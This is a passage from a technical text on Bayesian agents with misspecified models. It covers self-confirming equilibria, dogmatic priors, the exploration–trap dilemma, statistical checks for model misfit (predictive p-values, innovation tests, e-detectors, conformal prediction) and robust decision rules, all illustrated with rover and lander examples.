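| Self-confirming | Δ positive for solar, negative for wind | Settles on V or G, depending on early luck | Zero, or the full difference between the sources |
| Uniform dominance | Both Δs have the same sign | Settles on the model that fits better under both sources | Zero if that model recommends the better source, otherwise the full difference |
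| Self-defeating | Δ negative for solar, positive for wind | Never settles | The difference, times the share of days on the worse source |

The lander is in the self-confirming regime, with Δ equal to 0.5 for solar and −2 for wind. If it starts at even odds with both sources available and uses Thompson sampling, it settles on solar roughly one time in four. After 20 days with the turbine folded, the chance that it ever draws G again is well below 1 percent.

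As an example of the self-defeating regime, suppose that solar really yields 1 unit and wind 1.5. Model V predicts 3 from solar and 1 from wind, while G predicts 1 from solar and 3 from wind. Whichever source the lander uses, it gets less than its favoured model predicted, which is evidence for the other model. Δ is −2 for solar and +1 for wind. The log-odds can fluctuate without drifting away only if these changes cancel on average, so the lander uses solar on one day in three. It loses 0.5 units on each of those days, or about 0.17 a day overall, and more data never reduces this loss.

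Dai and colleagues describe a seller who chooses between a high and a low price while misjudging how strongly customers react to price. If the seller overestimates the reaction, they eventually stick to one price, possibly the wrong one. If they underestimate it, they may switch back and forth forever, because the high price sells less than either model predicts and the low price sells more.

If the same source is best under both models, Thompson sampling never tries the other source, because it tests only actions that are best under some hypothesis in the class. Dai and colleagues also argue that, under mild symmetry conditions, an agent has more difficulty keeping all its hypotheses under consideration as their number grows. An agent with a long list is therefore more likely to end up considering only one or a few of them.

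### The dogmatic prior

The lander's hypothesis class did not include the true hypothesis. Leike and Hutter showed with their dogmatic prior that an agent can also get stuck with a mistaken belief when its class contains every computable environment.

The construction of the dogmatic prior assumes rewards between 0 and 1. It starts with any computable policy π, such as "always use the panel", any small number ε, and an ordinary mixture ξ of all computable environments. A second environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but if the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. After rescaling, the dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε).

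While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to every observation. The posterior weight of ν therefore never moves, just as the survey vehicle's 99 percent never did. If the agent considers a departure, it expects 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, for a total of at most

ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 99 percent sure that any departure means disaster, and it will put up with an average reward only slightly above 0.01. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that predicts one bit in three correctly when it could get half of them right by guessing.

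This agent gives some probability to the true environment, so its forecasts of what happens under its own policy still become accurate, and its forecasting record would not reveal the problem.

The theorem undermines several claims of optimality. AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. Hutter had expected it to be universally optimal. It gets the highest possible score on the *Legg–Hutter intelligence measure*, which averages an agent's rewards over those environments, but only if the measure and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter prove that when the priors differ, a bad enough prior for AIXI can bring its score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure can also be given a prior under which an agent that does nothing gets an almost perfect score.

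Another standard is *Pareto optimality*, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets this standard, because for any rival policy, some computable environment gives the first policy high reward and the rival low reward from the moment they differ. Someone approving an agent should therefore treat "Bayes-optimal" as a statement about the agent's calculations given its prior, which may be terrible.

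The result depends on environments in which a mistake can be permanent. If the agent considers only environments that have finitely many states and always allow recovery from mistakes, and it plans further ahead as it ages, the Bayes-optimal policy learns to act optimally.

### Telling dogma from caution

Some departures from routine are fatal, and a rover has good reason to refuse to approach a cliff edge. Its behaviour and record may look the same as a dogmatic agent's, since neither record contains any falls. As with the survey vehicle's 99 percent, they differ in where the belief came from. The rover's belief that cliffs are dangerous is based on gravity, which it can measure on level ground, and on what happened to other machines.

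An agent with a dogmatic prior expects disaster if it departs from a particular policy, whatever that policy is. A designer can check for this by asking whether the agent would expect the same disasters if it had started with a different routine. A cliff is dangerous whichever routes a rover drove first, but a rover that expects disaster on every route except those it drove in its first week would have expected it on different routes if it had driven others that week.

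Long survival under a routine justifies only slightly more caution about leaving it. Suppose an agent starts with a 5 percent probability that any departure from its routine is fatal, 5 percent that the routine itself is fatal within a year, and 90 percent that neither is. If it survives the year, it can rule out a fatal routine. The probability that departures are fatal then rises from 5 percent to 5/95, or about 5.3 percent. The 99 percent in the dogmatic example could only come from the agent's prior.

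### What the remedies cost

Under *optimism*, the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out. If the lander had separate hypotheses about sun and wind, an optimistic rule would send it to the turbine at once, because wind might yield 2. With only V and G, the rule could fail, because a lander that dropped every hypothesis below 1 percent would have dropped G before the turbine unfolded. Optimism is also dangerous where mistakes are serious. The survey vehicle would act on hypothesis A and cross the steep slope even if it thought B equally likely.

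An agent using Thompson sampling experiments less as it becomes more certain. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that if the hypothesis class is countable and contains the truth, the expected gap between this method and the best policy shrinks to zero. Until then, the agent can lose a lot of reward by experimenting. In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly among 101 options. It knows that one option gives a reward of 0.99, exactly one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 rounds, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the sure 0.99 each time and earns 1 unit less in total than an agent that knew the best option from the start. An agent using Thompson sampling searches for the option that gives 1 and earns about 50 units less.

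The simplest remedy is to schedule tests regardless of what the agent believes. Suppose the lander must use wind on one day in every 100. Surprisingly, this doesn't change its mind. The wind day takes 2 off the log-odds of V on average, but the 99 solar days add 49.5. If f is the share of days on wind, the average daily change is

0.5(1 − f) − 2f = 0.5 − 2.5f,

which favours V unless f is above 20 percent. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, prove the general result behind this calculation: the frequency of an agent's past actions determines which hypotheses its posterior ends up favouring.

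The lander should therefore also compare its test results directly with its predictions. After five wind days, the average yield would be about 2, with a standard error of 0.45. Model V predicts 0, so the average would differ from the prediction by more than four standard errors, a discrepancy that the posterior would not show. These tests would take 500 days and, if V were true, would reduce the energy collected by 1 percent.

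A schedule can also become too sparse. If the agent tests on day t with probability 1/t, it runs about ten tests in its first 10,000 days, but only about two of them after day 1,000, so it could easily miss a change in its second decade. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that schedules with more frequent tests can still miss events that are rare enough.

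Trying reversible actions first limits the damage. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow an action only if the agent can probably return from it, or if it probably leads to a state similar to familiar ones. The survey vehicle could try 12 degrees, then 14, on slopes short enough to back down. It would get a warning before reaching 20 degrees if failures became gradually more common, but not if wheels suddenly started failing at 19. The agent's model may also be wrong about which actions are reversible. An agent limited to reversible actions would not discover something valuable on the far side of a one-way descent.

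A fleet can share the losses from a dangerous test. If hypothesis B is true, three test crossings at 20 degrees lose 150 units in total on average, or 7.5 units per vehicle in a fleet of 20. Each vehicle then avoids an average loss of 50 units every time it goes around such a slope. But 20 vehicles with the same software and prior will all make the same choice. If they all avoid steep ground, they collect 20 times as much data about gentle ground and none about steep ground, so someone has to assign the test to one of them. The result applies to the other vehicles only if their wheels and terrain are similar enough.

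In a simulator, a crash does almost no harm, so the agent can try anything. But, as with a prior learned from simulated sites, the results depend on what the engineers assumed. If they assumed hypothesis A, a million simulated crossings at 20 degrees would only confirm it. Simulation is most useful where the physics is well known but the agent hasn't worked out the consequences.

### Why no agent can learn everything safely

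Some actions are traps, meaning that the agent can't recover from them. Leike's thesis repeats an example of Hutter's with two doors. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0, and nothing shows which is which. An agent that always picks the same door gets no reward if that door is the bad one. An agent that picks at random loses half the possible reward on average, whichever door is good. No amount of intelligence helps, because the agent can only find out which door is good by going through one, and it can't go back.

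Nobody can guarantee a limit on regret across environments with different traps, so *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) instead requires an agent to learn to make the best of whatever situation it ends up in. Lattimore and Hutter had defined two versions of this standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). A *strongly asymptotically optimal* agent eventually acts as well as possible from its current position in every environment in the class, while a *weakly* optimal one does so on average over time.

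Ordinary Bayesian agents don't meet either standard in the class of all computable environments, because they eventually stop exploring. Laurent Orseau called this the *good enough effect*. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 forever after. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that the rewards of 1 never start, and it values each step's reward at 90 percent of the previous step's. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a trial at step 100 gives no reward, the agent is about 99 percent sure that the rewards will never start. Another trial is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the rewards start at the next step.

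Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless the true environment offers nearly perfect rewards forever, an agent that meets the strong standard will with probability one either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome *incapacitation*, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally destroy itself.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it tries a risky behaviour ten times and then gives it up for good. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen but in which an eleventh try would bring perfect rewards forever. The agent would fall short of the best policy there, so it can't be strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore repeat every behaviour without end, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If one of those behaviours has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time,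 its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, and this approaches zero with further attempts. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

An agent can also meet the standard without avoiding traps. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demo of such agents, notes that every policy counts as asymptotically optimal once the agent is in a trap, because no other policy would do better from there. Leike's thesis describes the choice in a sentence suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

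These theorems concern unlimited time and every computable environment, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all of those environments. The theorems therefore don't imply that a real lander with a thirty-year mission and a modest list of hypotheses is doomed. But the dilemma remains wherever a dangerous action might also be valuable. As a child, a co-author on the 2020 paper wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring because of the risk.

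The designer therefore has to decide which beliefs the agent may test for itself and which must wait for evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a rover earns 1 unit a day, and an untested shortcut has an even chance of raising that to 1.2. If the crossing destroys the rover with probability q, trying it pays on average when

(1 − q) × 1.1 > 1,

or when q is below about 9 percent. The time left makes no difference, because the possible gain and the possible loss both grow with it. A harmless test with a fixed cost, like a day on the turbine, is better made early, while there is still time to benefit.

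Until some machine has crossed similar ground, the rover's estimate of q depends on its prior. A rover that made the survey vehicle's error, and estimated q at 1.5 percent when it was really 50 percent, would take the shortcut and lose, on average, 45 percent of the value of its remaining mission.

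## Detecting that the model no longer fits

A posterior only ranks the hypotheses it contains, so it can't show that all of them predict badly. To detect this, an agent needs a separate check that compares its observations with the predictions of its whole model.

### Predictive checks

In 1980 the statistician George Box separated estimating a model's parameters, for which he thought the posterior was enough, from criticising the model. Criticism means asking whether the data look like something the model would produce. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, develop this view. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, simulates a data set y_rep of the same size as the real one, y, and repeats this many times. It then compares some summary T of the real data with the simulated ones. The *posterior predictive p-value* is

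P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y),

and a very small value means that the model almost never produces data as extreme as the real data.

The choice of T determines what the check can detect. For example, suppose the agent assumes a fixed bias for a coin that alternates between heads and tails. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the p-value for the number of heads is 53 percent, because the agent estimated the coin's bias from that number, but the p-value for the number of switches between heads and tails is about 1 in 10³⁰.

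Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their own work on American voters. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. They plotted the survey data against the fitted curves, saw that the effect varied, and fitted a larger model, without calculating the probability that either model was true. The larger model showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

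Some Bayesians object to such checks. Mark Schervish wrote in a 1995 textbook that significance tests without a stated alternative have no role in Bayesian theory. On this view, someone who doubts a model should give the alternatives some prior probability and update by Bayes' rule. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list all the alternatives. Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" doesn't help, since nobody knows how probable the data would be under it. Physicists knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

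The reply seems right for a machine, which has only the hypotheses its designer wrote down. But a check without an alternative doesn't show how much a misfit matters. All models are slightly false, and a check with enough data will reject any of them. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, therefore treats checking as a way to explore how model and data differ, not as a test with a fixed rejection rate. An unattended machine can't explore graphs, so its designer has to decide beforehand which differences matter and how large they must be.

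### Testing a filter's errors

Tracking filters have a predictive check built in. Before each measurement z, a Kalman filter predicts its value. The difference is the *innovation* ν, and the filter also calculates how large ν should be, as a covariance S. The *normalised innovation squared*, or NIS, is

NIS = νᵀS⁻¹ν, with S = HPHᵀ + R.

P is the covariance of the predicted state, H converts states into measurements, and R is the covariance of the measurement noise. If the filter's model is right, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution with an average of m, the number of quantities measured. For a single run, *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages the NIS over the last K measurements, and K times this average should follow a chi-square distribution with Km degrees of freedom. An average well above m means the filter is overconfident or biased, and one well below m means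 it is too cautious.

In the gyroscope example, the filter assumes a constant offset, but the offset drifts by 0.01 units a day and the measurement error is 1 unit. Over a 100-day window, the average NIS of a filter whose model fits has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 1.49. The drift would push the average past that level after about 115 days, when the estimate would be off by more than 100 times its reported uncertainty. Averaging the signed innovations would detect the drift sooner, after about 80 days at the same false-alarm rate, because drift pushes them all in the same direction.

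Many filters discard measurements with a large NIS as outliers, which distorts the check. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates that if a filter measures two quantities and keeps the 95 percent of measurements that fit best, the average NIS of the kept measurements should be 1.685 instead of 2. An engineer who expects 2 would wrongly conclude that the filter overestimates its uncertainty. In a simulated tracker, automatic tuning that made this mistake set the noise variance about 20 percent too low, which caused the filter to reject more valid measurements. The filter should also count its rejections. If it should reject 5 measurements in 100 but rejects 15, something has probably changed.

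A learned model can pass a consistency test because its noise term has absorbed its errors. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (Herz, Pals and colleagues, 2026) calls this *noise masking*. For example, when the gyroscope estimate is off by 1 unit, doubling the measurement noise variance R brings the average normalized innovation squared (NIS) back to 1 without correcting the estimate.

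The NIS also covers only what the filter measures. Checking the estimated state requires the true state, which engineers usually know only in simulation. In work by Or, correcting the NIS did not bring the state errors into line with the filter's calculated uncertainty. According to *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015), a mapping filter typically becomes overconfident when it seems to gain information in a direction it can't observe.

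### An alarm for thirty years

A daily test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 will give about eleven false alarms in thirty years. An *e-process* avoids this problem. It is a running score that is never negative and, if the model is right, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the model at odds that are fair under the model. If the model is right, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks it.

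The simplest e-process multiplies together the likelihood ratios of a rival model against the current one. Over a long mission, though, years of normal data would leave it as slow to react as the wind station was. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process every day and adding them all up. For a known rival, the total M follows a simple rule,

Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1),

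where Lₙ is the likelihood ratio for day n. If nothing has changed, the expected total after m days is at most m. An alarm that sounds when M reaches A therefore has at most an m/A chance of sounding falsely within m days.

Suppose a station forecasts a bearing's temperature every day, and its errors normally have a mean of zero. Thirty years is 10,957 days, so a false-alarm chance of at most 1 percent requires a threshold of about 1.1 million. To detect a rise of δ standard deviations, the station uses

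Lₙ = exp(δxₙ − δ²/2),

where xₙ is the day's forecast error in standard deviations. After such a rise, log M grows by δ²/2 a day on average. The logarithm of the threshold is 13.9, so a rise of 1 standard deviation takes about 13.9/0.5, or 28 days, to set off the alarm.

| Rise in the average error | Delay with a 1 percent false-alarm chance | Delay with a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 days | 23 days |
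| 0.5 standard deviations | 111 days | 93 days |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 7.6 years | 6.4 years |

Accepting ten times as many false alarms saves little time, so a strict threshold is a good choice here. Monitoring 100 bearings at the same overall chance of a false alarm would lengthen the first delay only from 28 to 37 days.

The table assumes that the designer guessed δ correctly. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, drop that assumption. Their detector works without being given the old average, the new average, or the direction of the change, and its delay is still approximately log A divided by δ²/2 for high thresholds and late enough changes. For missions with no end date, they also construct a version that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, but this version has an additional delay that grows with the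 logarithm of the time before the change.

A designer can also make the alarm ignore small errors by treating a range of averages as normal. Shin and colleagues tested this on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had been losing. They counted any average points difference of −1 or below as normal and looked for a rise above +1. They set the threshold to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average, and the alarm sounded in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

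### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

These alarms work only after outcomes are observed, which may be too late. A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks the situation before the agent acts. For the survey vehicle, comparing the slope ahead with the steepest slope on record would be enough. For the probe's two valves, checking the range of each setting separately would miss the danger at (1, −1), but checking the difference between the settings would catch it.

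Cameras produce inputs with too many dimensions for such rules, so many detectors rely on the network's uncertainty, or on how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither quantity measures unfamiliarity. For example, a rover's classifier trained only on sand and gravel may be unsure about very fine gravel, which it has often seen, but confidently label a sheet of ice as sand. The paper finds that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs don't remove the problem.

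No detector can work for every kind of novelty. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that, for any detector and any set of familiar conditions, the detector does no better than guessing on some distribution of unfamiliar inputs. The designer therefore has to decide which kinds of novelty to look for.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's warnings can also be false. If a detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2 percent of its warnings are correct. An operator who gets about fifty false warnings for every real one will soon start to ignore the warnings.

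### What adaptive conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a prediction interval. For 90 percent coverage, it makes the interval wide enough to have contained about 90 percent of past outcomes. If the days are exchangeable, the interval contains the next outcome with a probability of at least 90 percent. To cope with change, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed *adaptive conformal inference* in 2021. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that adjusts the half-width q of the interval after each outcome:

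qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α).

Here eₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it didn't, α is the target miss rate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1 degrees, each miss moves both ends of the interval outward by 0.09 degrees, and each success moves them inward by 0.01 degrees.

The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. Suppose no forecast is ever off by more than B. If q rises above B, the interval can't miss, so q falls again. If q drops below zero, the interval always misses, so q rises. The total change in q therefore never exceeds B + η, and since that total is η times the sum of the eₜ − α,

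|number of misses − αT| ≤ (B + η)/η

after T days. With B = 10 degrees, the right side is 101. Over thirty years, the miss rate must be within 0.9 percentage points of 10 percent, whatever the weather does.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. If one day in ten has a dust storm, intervals that contain the outcome on every calm day and miss it on every stormy day have exactly 90 percent coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a long-run average doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time, or a useful interval. An agent could also reach 90 percent coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

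Gui and colleagues also show that holding the average too close to its target makes individual intervals worse. Even an ideal forecaster, with a 10 percent chance of missing each day, would by chance end up about 31 misses above or below the expected 1,096 in thirty years. A rule that holds the count much closer than this must sometimes change a correct interval just to adjust the total. The researchers prove that the resulting loss of performance depends on how fast the allowed error in the miss rate shrinks. If it shrinks no faster than 1/√T, an algorithm can meet the requirement and still do as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. Any faster rate causes a growing loss, and the fixed-step rule above enforces the fastest rate they consider, 1/T.

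The method is still useful for correcting a general change in error size. *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the costs of AI agents, set its bounds using short conversations and then applied them to long ones. The fixed bounds covered 98.8 percent of cases instead of the intended 90, so the system rejected work needlessly. Adaptive updating brought coverage back to 90.0 percent. But the agent must learn the outcomes promptly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) derives an upper limit on the coverage error, and this limit grows the more the environment changes before each outcome arrives.

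### Errors that averages hide

An agent that is overconfident on one kind of task and underconfident on another can look calibrated overall because the errors cancel. A reviewer who knows the two kinds can separate them with a selection rule, but often nobody knows how to divide the tasks.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, try to find the divisions automatically. They train a network to place inputs near each other when the forecaster makes similar errors on them, then average the difference between outcome and confidence in each neighbourhood. A penalty stops the network from isolating single inputs, whose errors would be mostly chance. They applied this to twelve language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and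 that region contained 41 percent of the test questions on average. Correcting confidence region by region reduced the errors, while standard methods, which use only the stated confidence, often made well-calibrated regions worse. In several model families, the variation between regions increased with model size.

Herz and colleagues describe *blind uncertainty*, in which a model of a chaotic system is calibrated on average but its uncertainty does not increase when the system enters an unstable phase.

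Calibrated inputs can also add up to a wrong belief. If a vision model's claim is right 60 percent of the time, it adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the log-odds. If the model makes the same wrong claim in ten observations of an object, and the agent treats them as independent, the agent's probability for that claim rises from 50 to 98 percent. In *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps*, Heckman, Biggie and colleagues (2026) studied robot maps that combine such claims over many observations. Even after they had calibrated the vision model's confidence for each kind of object, only 43.9 percent of the objects the map listed as cars were cars.

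Their remedy checks each claim against a separate perception channel when the claim arrives, and rejects it if the two conflict. This raised the figure for cars to 99.7 percent, which is a best case because the second channel used the data set's correct labels, the same ones used to score the map. With an ordinary image-labelling program, the figure was still 98.3 percent for cars but only 53 percent for traffic signs. The check also can't help with claims that the second channel can't assess.

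### Instruments that drift

In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), Zhang and Li consider an instrument whose readings are

yₜ = θ + εₜ + bₜ,

where θ is the true value, εₜ is noise, and bₜ is a slowly growing bias that the agent's model leaves out. The estimate converges to θ plus the average bias, and the agent becomes steadily more certain of it. In their simulation the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bias grows by 0.002 per reading. After 1,000 readings, the estimate is off by about 1.0, but the agent reports an uncertainty of 0.03. Forgetting old data makes matters worse. An average of the last 200 readings is off by 1.8, because it follows the faulty instrument more closely.

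Zhang and Li's simulation doesn't establish their conclusion that no internal check can detect this kind of failure. They checked only the mean and variance of the residuals from the final estimate, and that mean is close to zero for any data. Comparing the first 500 readings with the last 500 would reveal a difference of 1 unit, or 16 standard errors. A simple test for a trend did find the drift in their real example, the average colour of a group of stars in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey.

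Their conclusion does hold if the true quantity may be changing too. Suppose a station tracks air temperature and allows for a slowly changing climate, while its thermometer drifts by 0.1 degrees a year. The station forecasts tomorrow's *reading* well, so its innovations are normal and its intervals have the right coverage, but after thirty years its temperature estimate is off by 3 degrees. The readings depend only on the sum of temperature and bias, so the station can't use them to separate the two, just as the two weights couldn't be separated using the valve records. The station needs an outside reference, such as the freezing point of a pure substance or a second thermometer that ages differently, since an identical one might drift in the same way.

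### Switching to a rival model

An agent may also carry a rival model and switch when the rival fits better. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that learns and acts using one model at a time. In each period it calculates the *Bayes factor*,

P(data | rival) / P(data | current model),

and switches if this exceeds a threshold above 1. The Easley switching rule compares the agent with a learner that assumes almost nothing, whereas here the agent needs a specific rival.

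Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the true model, exactly when it supports a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model has some chance of settling into. The lander that used only its solar panel is in such an equilibrium. If the rival is the true model, which says that it is both sunny and windy, the two models predict the same yield from the panel, so each solar day leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. But if the lander's model put the solar yield at 1.1 instead of 1, the true model would gain 0.005 in log-odds a day, and the Bayes factor would pass a threshold of 20 after about 600 days.

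The agent must also start with beliefs concentrated near the equilibrium. If they were more spread out, some rival would be sure to displace the model. Ba applies the theory to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and never learn that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and gradually find out.

Adding more rivals can raise the risk of abandoning a true model. If the current model is true, the Bayes factor of any one fixed rival is an e-process, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. With 100 rivals, those 5 percent limits add up to more than 100 percent, so they no longer limit the chance that at least one rival reaches 20. Ba shows that even the true model may not last against an unlimited number of rivals. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of rivals.

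### Which failures show up before they do harm

A test can detect a gradual failure in time if the evidence builds up faster than the damage. Suppose the station's bearing seizes when wear has raised its temperature by 3 standard deviations. With the 1 percent threshold and a test that matches the pattern of wear, the average results are as follows.

| Rise per day, in standard deviations | Alarm | Seizure |
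|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Day 94 | Day 300 |
| 0.1 | Day 20 | Day 30 |
| 1 | Day 4 | Day 3 |

A designer can do this calculation for each part that wears out. If the alarm comes too late, measuring hourly instead of daily may help, provided the hourly errors are nearly independent.

An agent can detect new conditions before any damage occurs if a sensor measures what is new about them. The survey vehicle can detect a 20-degree slope before it starts to cross. This warning shows only that the slope is unfamiliar, and deciding how to respond is a separate problem.

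An agent can't detect some failures in advance from its own data. It can't discover that a belief about an action is false until it takes that action, and it may not be able to detect a drifting instrument without an outside reference. If hypothesis B is true and the survey vehicle starts crossing steep slopes, an alarm with a log-odds threshold of 13.9 would sound after about nine crossings, when about four wheels would already have failed.

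## Deciding when the posterior cannot be trusted

An alarm can show that a vehicle's model has failed, and a sensor can show that the slope ahead is steeper than any on record. The vehicle must still choose an action, and the only model it has may be wrong in ways nobody has listed.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

*Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2017) separates three kinds of uncertainty. *Risk* is uncertainty within a model, such as whether a wheel with a 1 percent failure rate will fail on the next crossing. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about how much weight to give each of several models, such as the survey vehicle's hypotheses A and B. *Misspecification* is uncertainty about the models themselves, all of which may have unknown flaws.

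An agent that averages over its posterior treats ambiguity just like risk. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) recounts Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 objection. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A sensible person who prefers bets with known chances might bet on red rather than black, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

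Misspecification is harder to handle. *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) explains that anyone who knew exactly how a model was wrong would repair it, while someone who allows for too many possible errors may find little useful to say about the decision. Every rule for cautious choice therefore has to allow for a limited range of possible errors.

### The worst case in a set

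A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that an agent uses in place of a single one to represent its belief. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences obey a certain short list of axioms exactly when they rank each action a by its worst expected utility over a closed, convex set C of distributions:

V(a) = min E_P[u(a)], over all P in C.

The agent then picks the action with the highest V, so the rule is called *maxmin*. This rule explains Ellsberg's bets. If the share of black balls could be anything from 0 to 2/3, the worst chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. In the second choice, it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

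The survey vehicle gains 5 units by crossing the 20-degree slope and loses 100 if a wheel fails. If the credal set allows any weight from 0 to 1 on hypothesis B, the worst-case failure rate is 50 percent and crossing then has an expected value of −45, so the vehicle goes around. The 10,000 gentle crossings don't narrow this range of weights, so the range reflects the vehicle's ignorance about steep ground, unlike the single figure of 99 percent for A.

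The decision now depends on the limits of the set. If the designer caps B's weight at 5 percent, the worst failure rate is 3.45 percent, crossing is worth 1.55, and the vehicle crosses. The decision changes at a cap of 8.2 percent. A set that is too wide causes *paralysis*. If the set also includes a distribution under which the detour is as dangerous as the slope, the rule gives the vehicle no reason to prefer either.

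### A penalty for implausible models

Maxmin gives every distribution in the set an equal say and ignores every distribution outside it. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a smoother rule in 2001. The agent starts with one model q and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any distribution p, but pays a price that grows with the KL divergence between them:

V(a) = min { E_p[u(a)] + KL(p ‖ q)/λ }, over all p.

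Here λ measures the agent's concern about misspecification. At λ = 0 the agent trusts q completely, and as λ increases, the opponent can afford larger changes. The minimum has a simple formula,

V(a) = −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λu(a))],

so the agent never has to search through the alternatives.

Suppose a vehicle has only hypothesis A, under which the failure rate is 1 percent on all slopes. The table shows how it values the 20-degree crossing.

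| Concern λ | Failure rate the opponent chooses | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 3.3 |
| 0.02 | 6.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.03 | 16.9% | −0.8 |
| 0.05 | 60% | −13.1 |

The vehicle stops crossing when λ reaches about 0.028. Designers can use the middle column to choose λ, because they can judge whether a 7 percent failure rate is credible more easily than whether 0.02 is a reasonable level of concern. They need to choose λ separately for each kind of decision, since the same λ produces larger changes when the stakes are higher.

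Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine this penalty with a set of models. The opponent pays according to the distance from the nearest model in the set. When deviations become infinitely expensive, the rule turns into maxmin over the set, which they call neutral towards misspecification because such an agent acts as if one of its models were correct. (In their notation a larger λ means less concern.)

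The KL penalty is infinite for any p that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q. A vehicle whose model assigns zero probability to tipping over will therefore never guard against it, however large λ is.

### Does a good record relax the agent too soon?

A fixed λ makes the agent equally cautious whether its model has predicted well or badly. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the concern depend on the record. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, calculates the penalised value of each action under each of its models, and averages these values by posterior weight. After t observations it sets

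λ = LLR/(ct),

where LLR is the log-likelihood advantage of the best alternative over the best model in the agent's class. The alternatives come from a much wider family, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. The better the agent's models explain the past, the less it worries.

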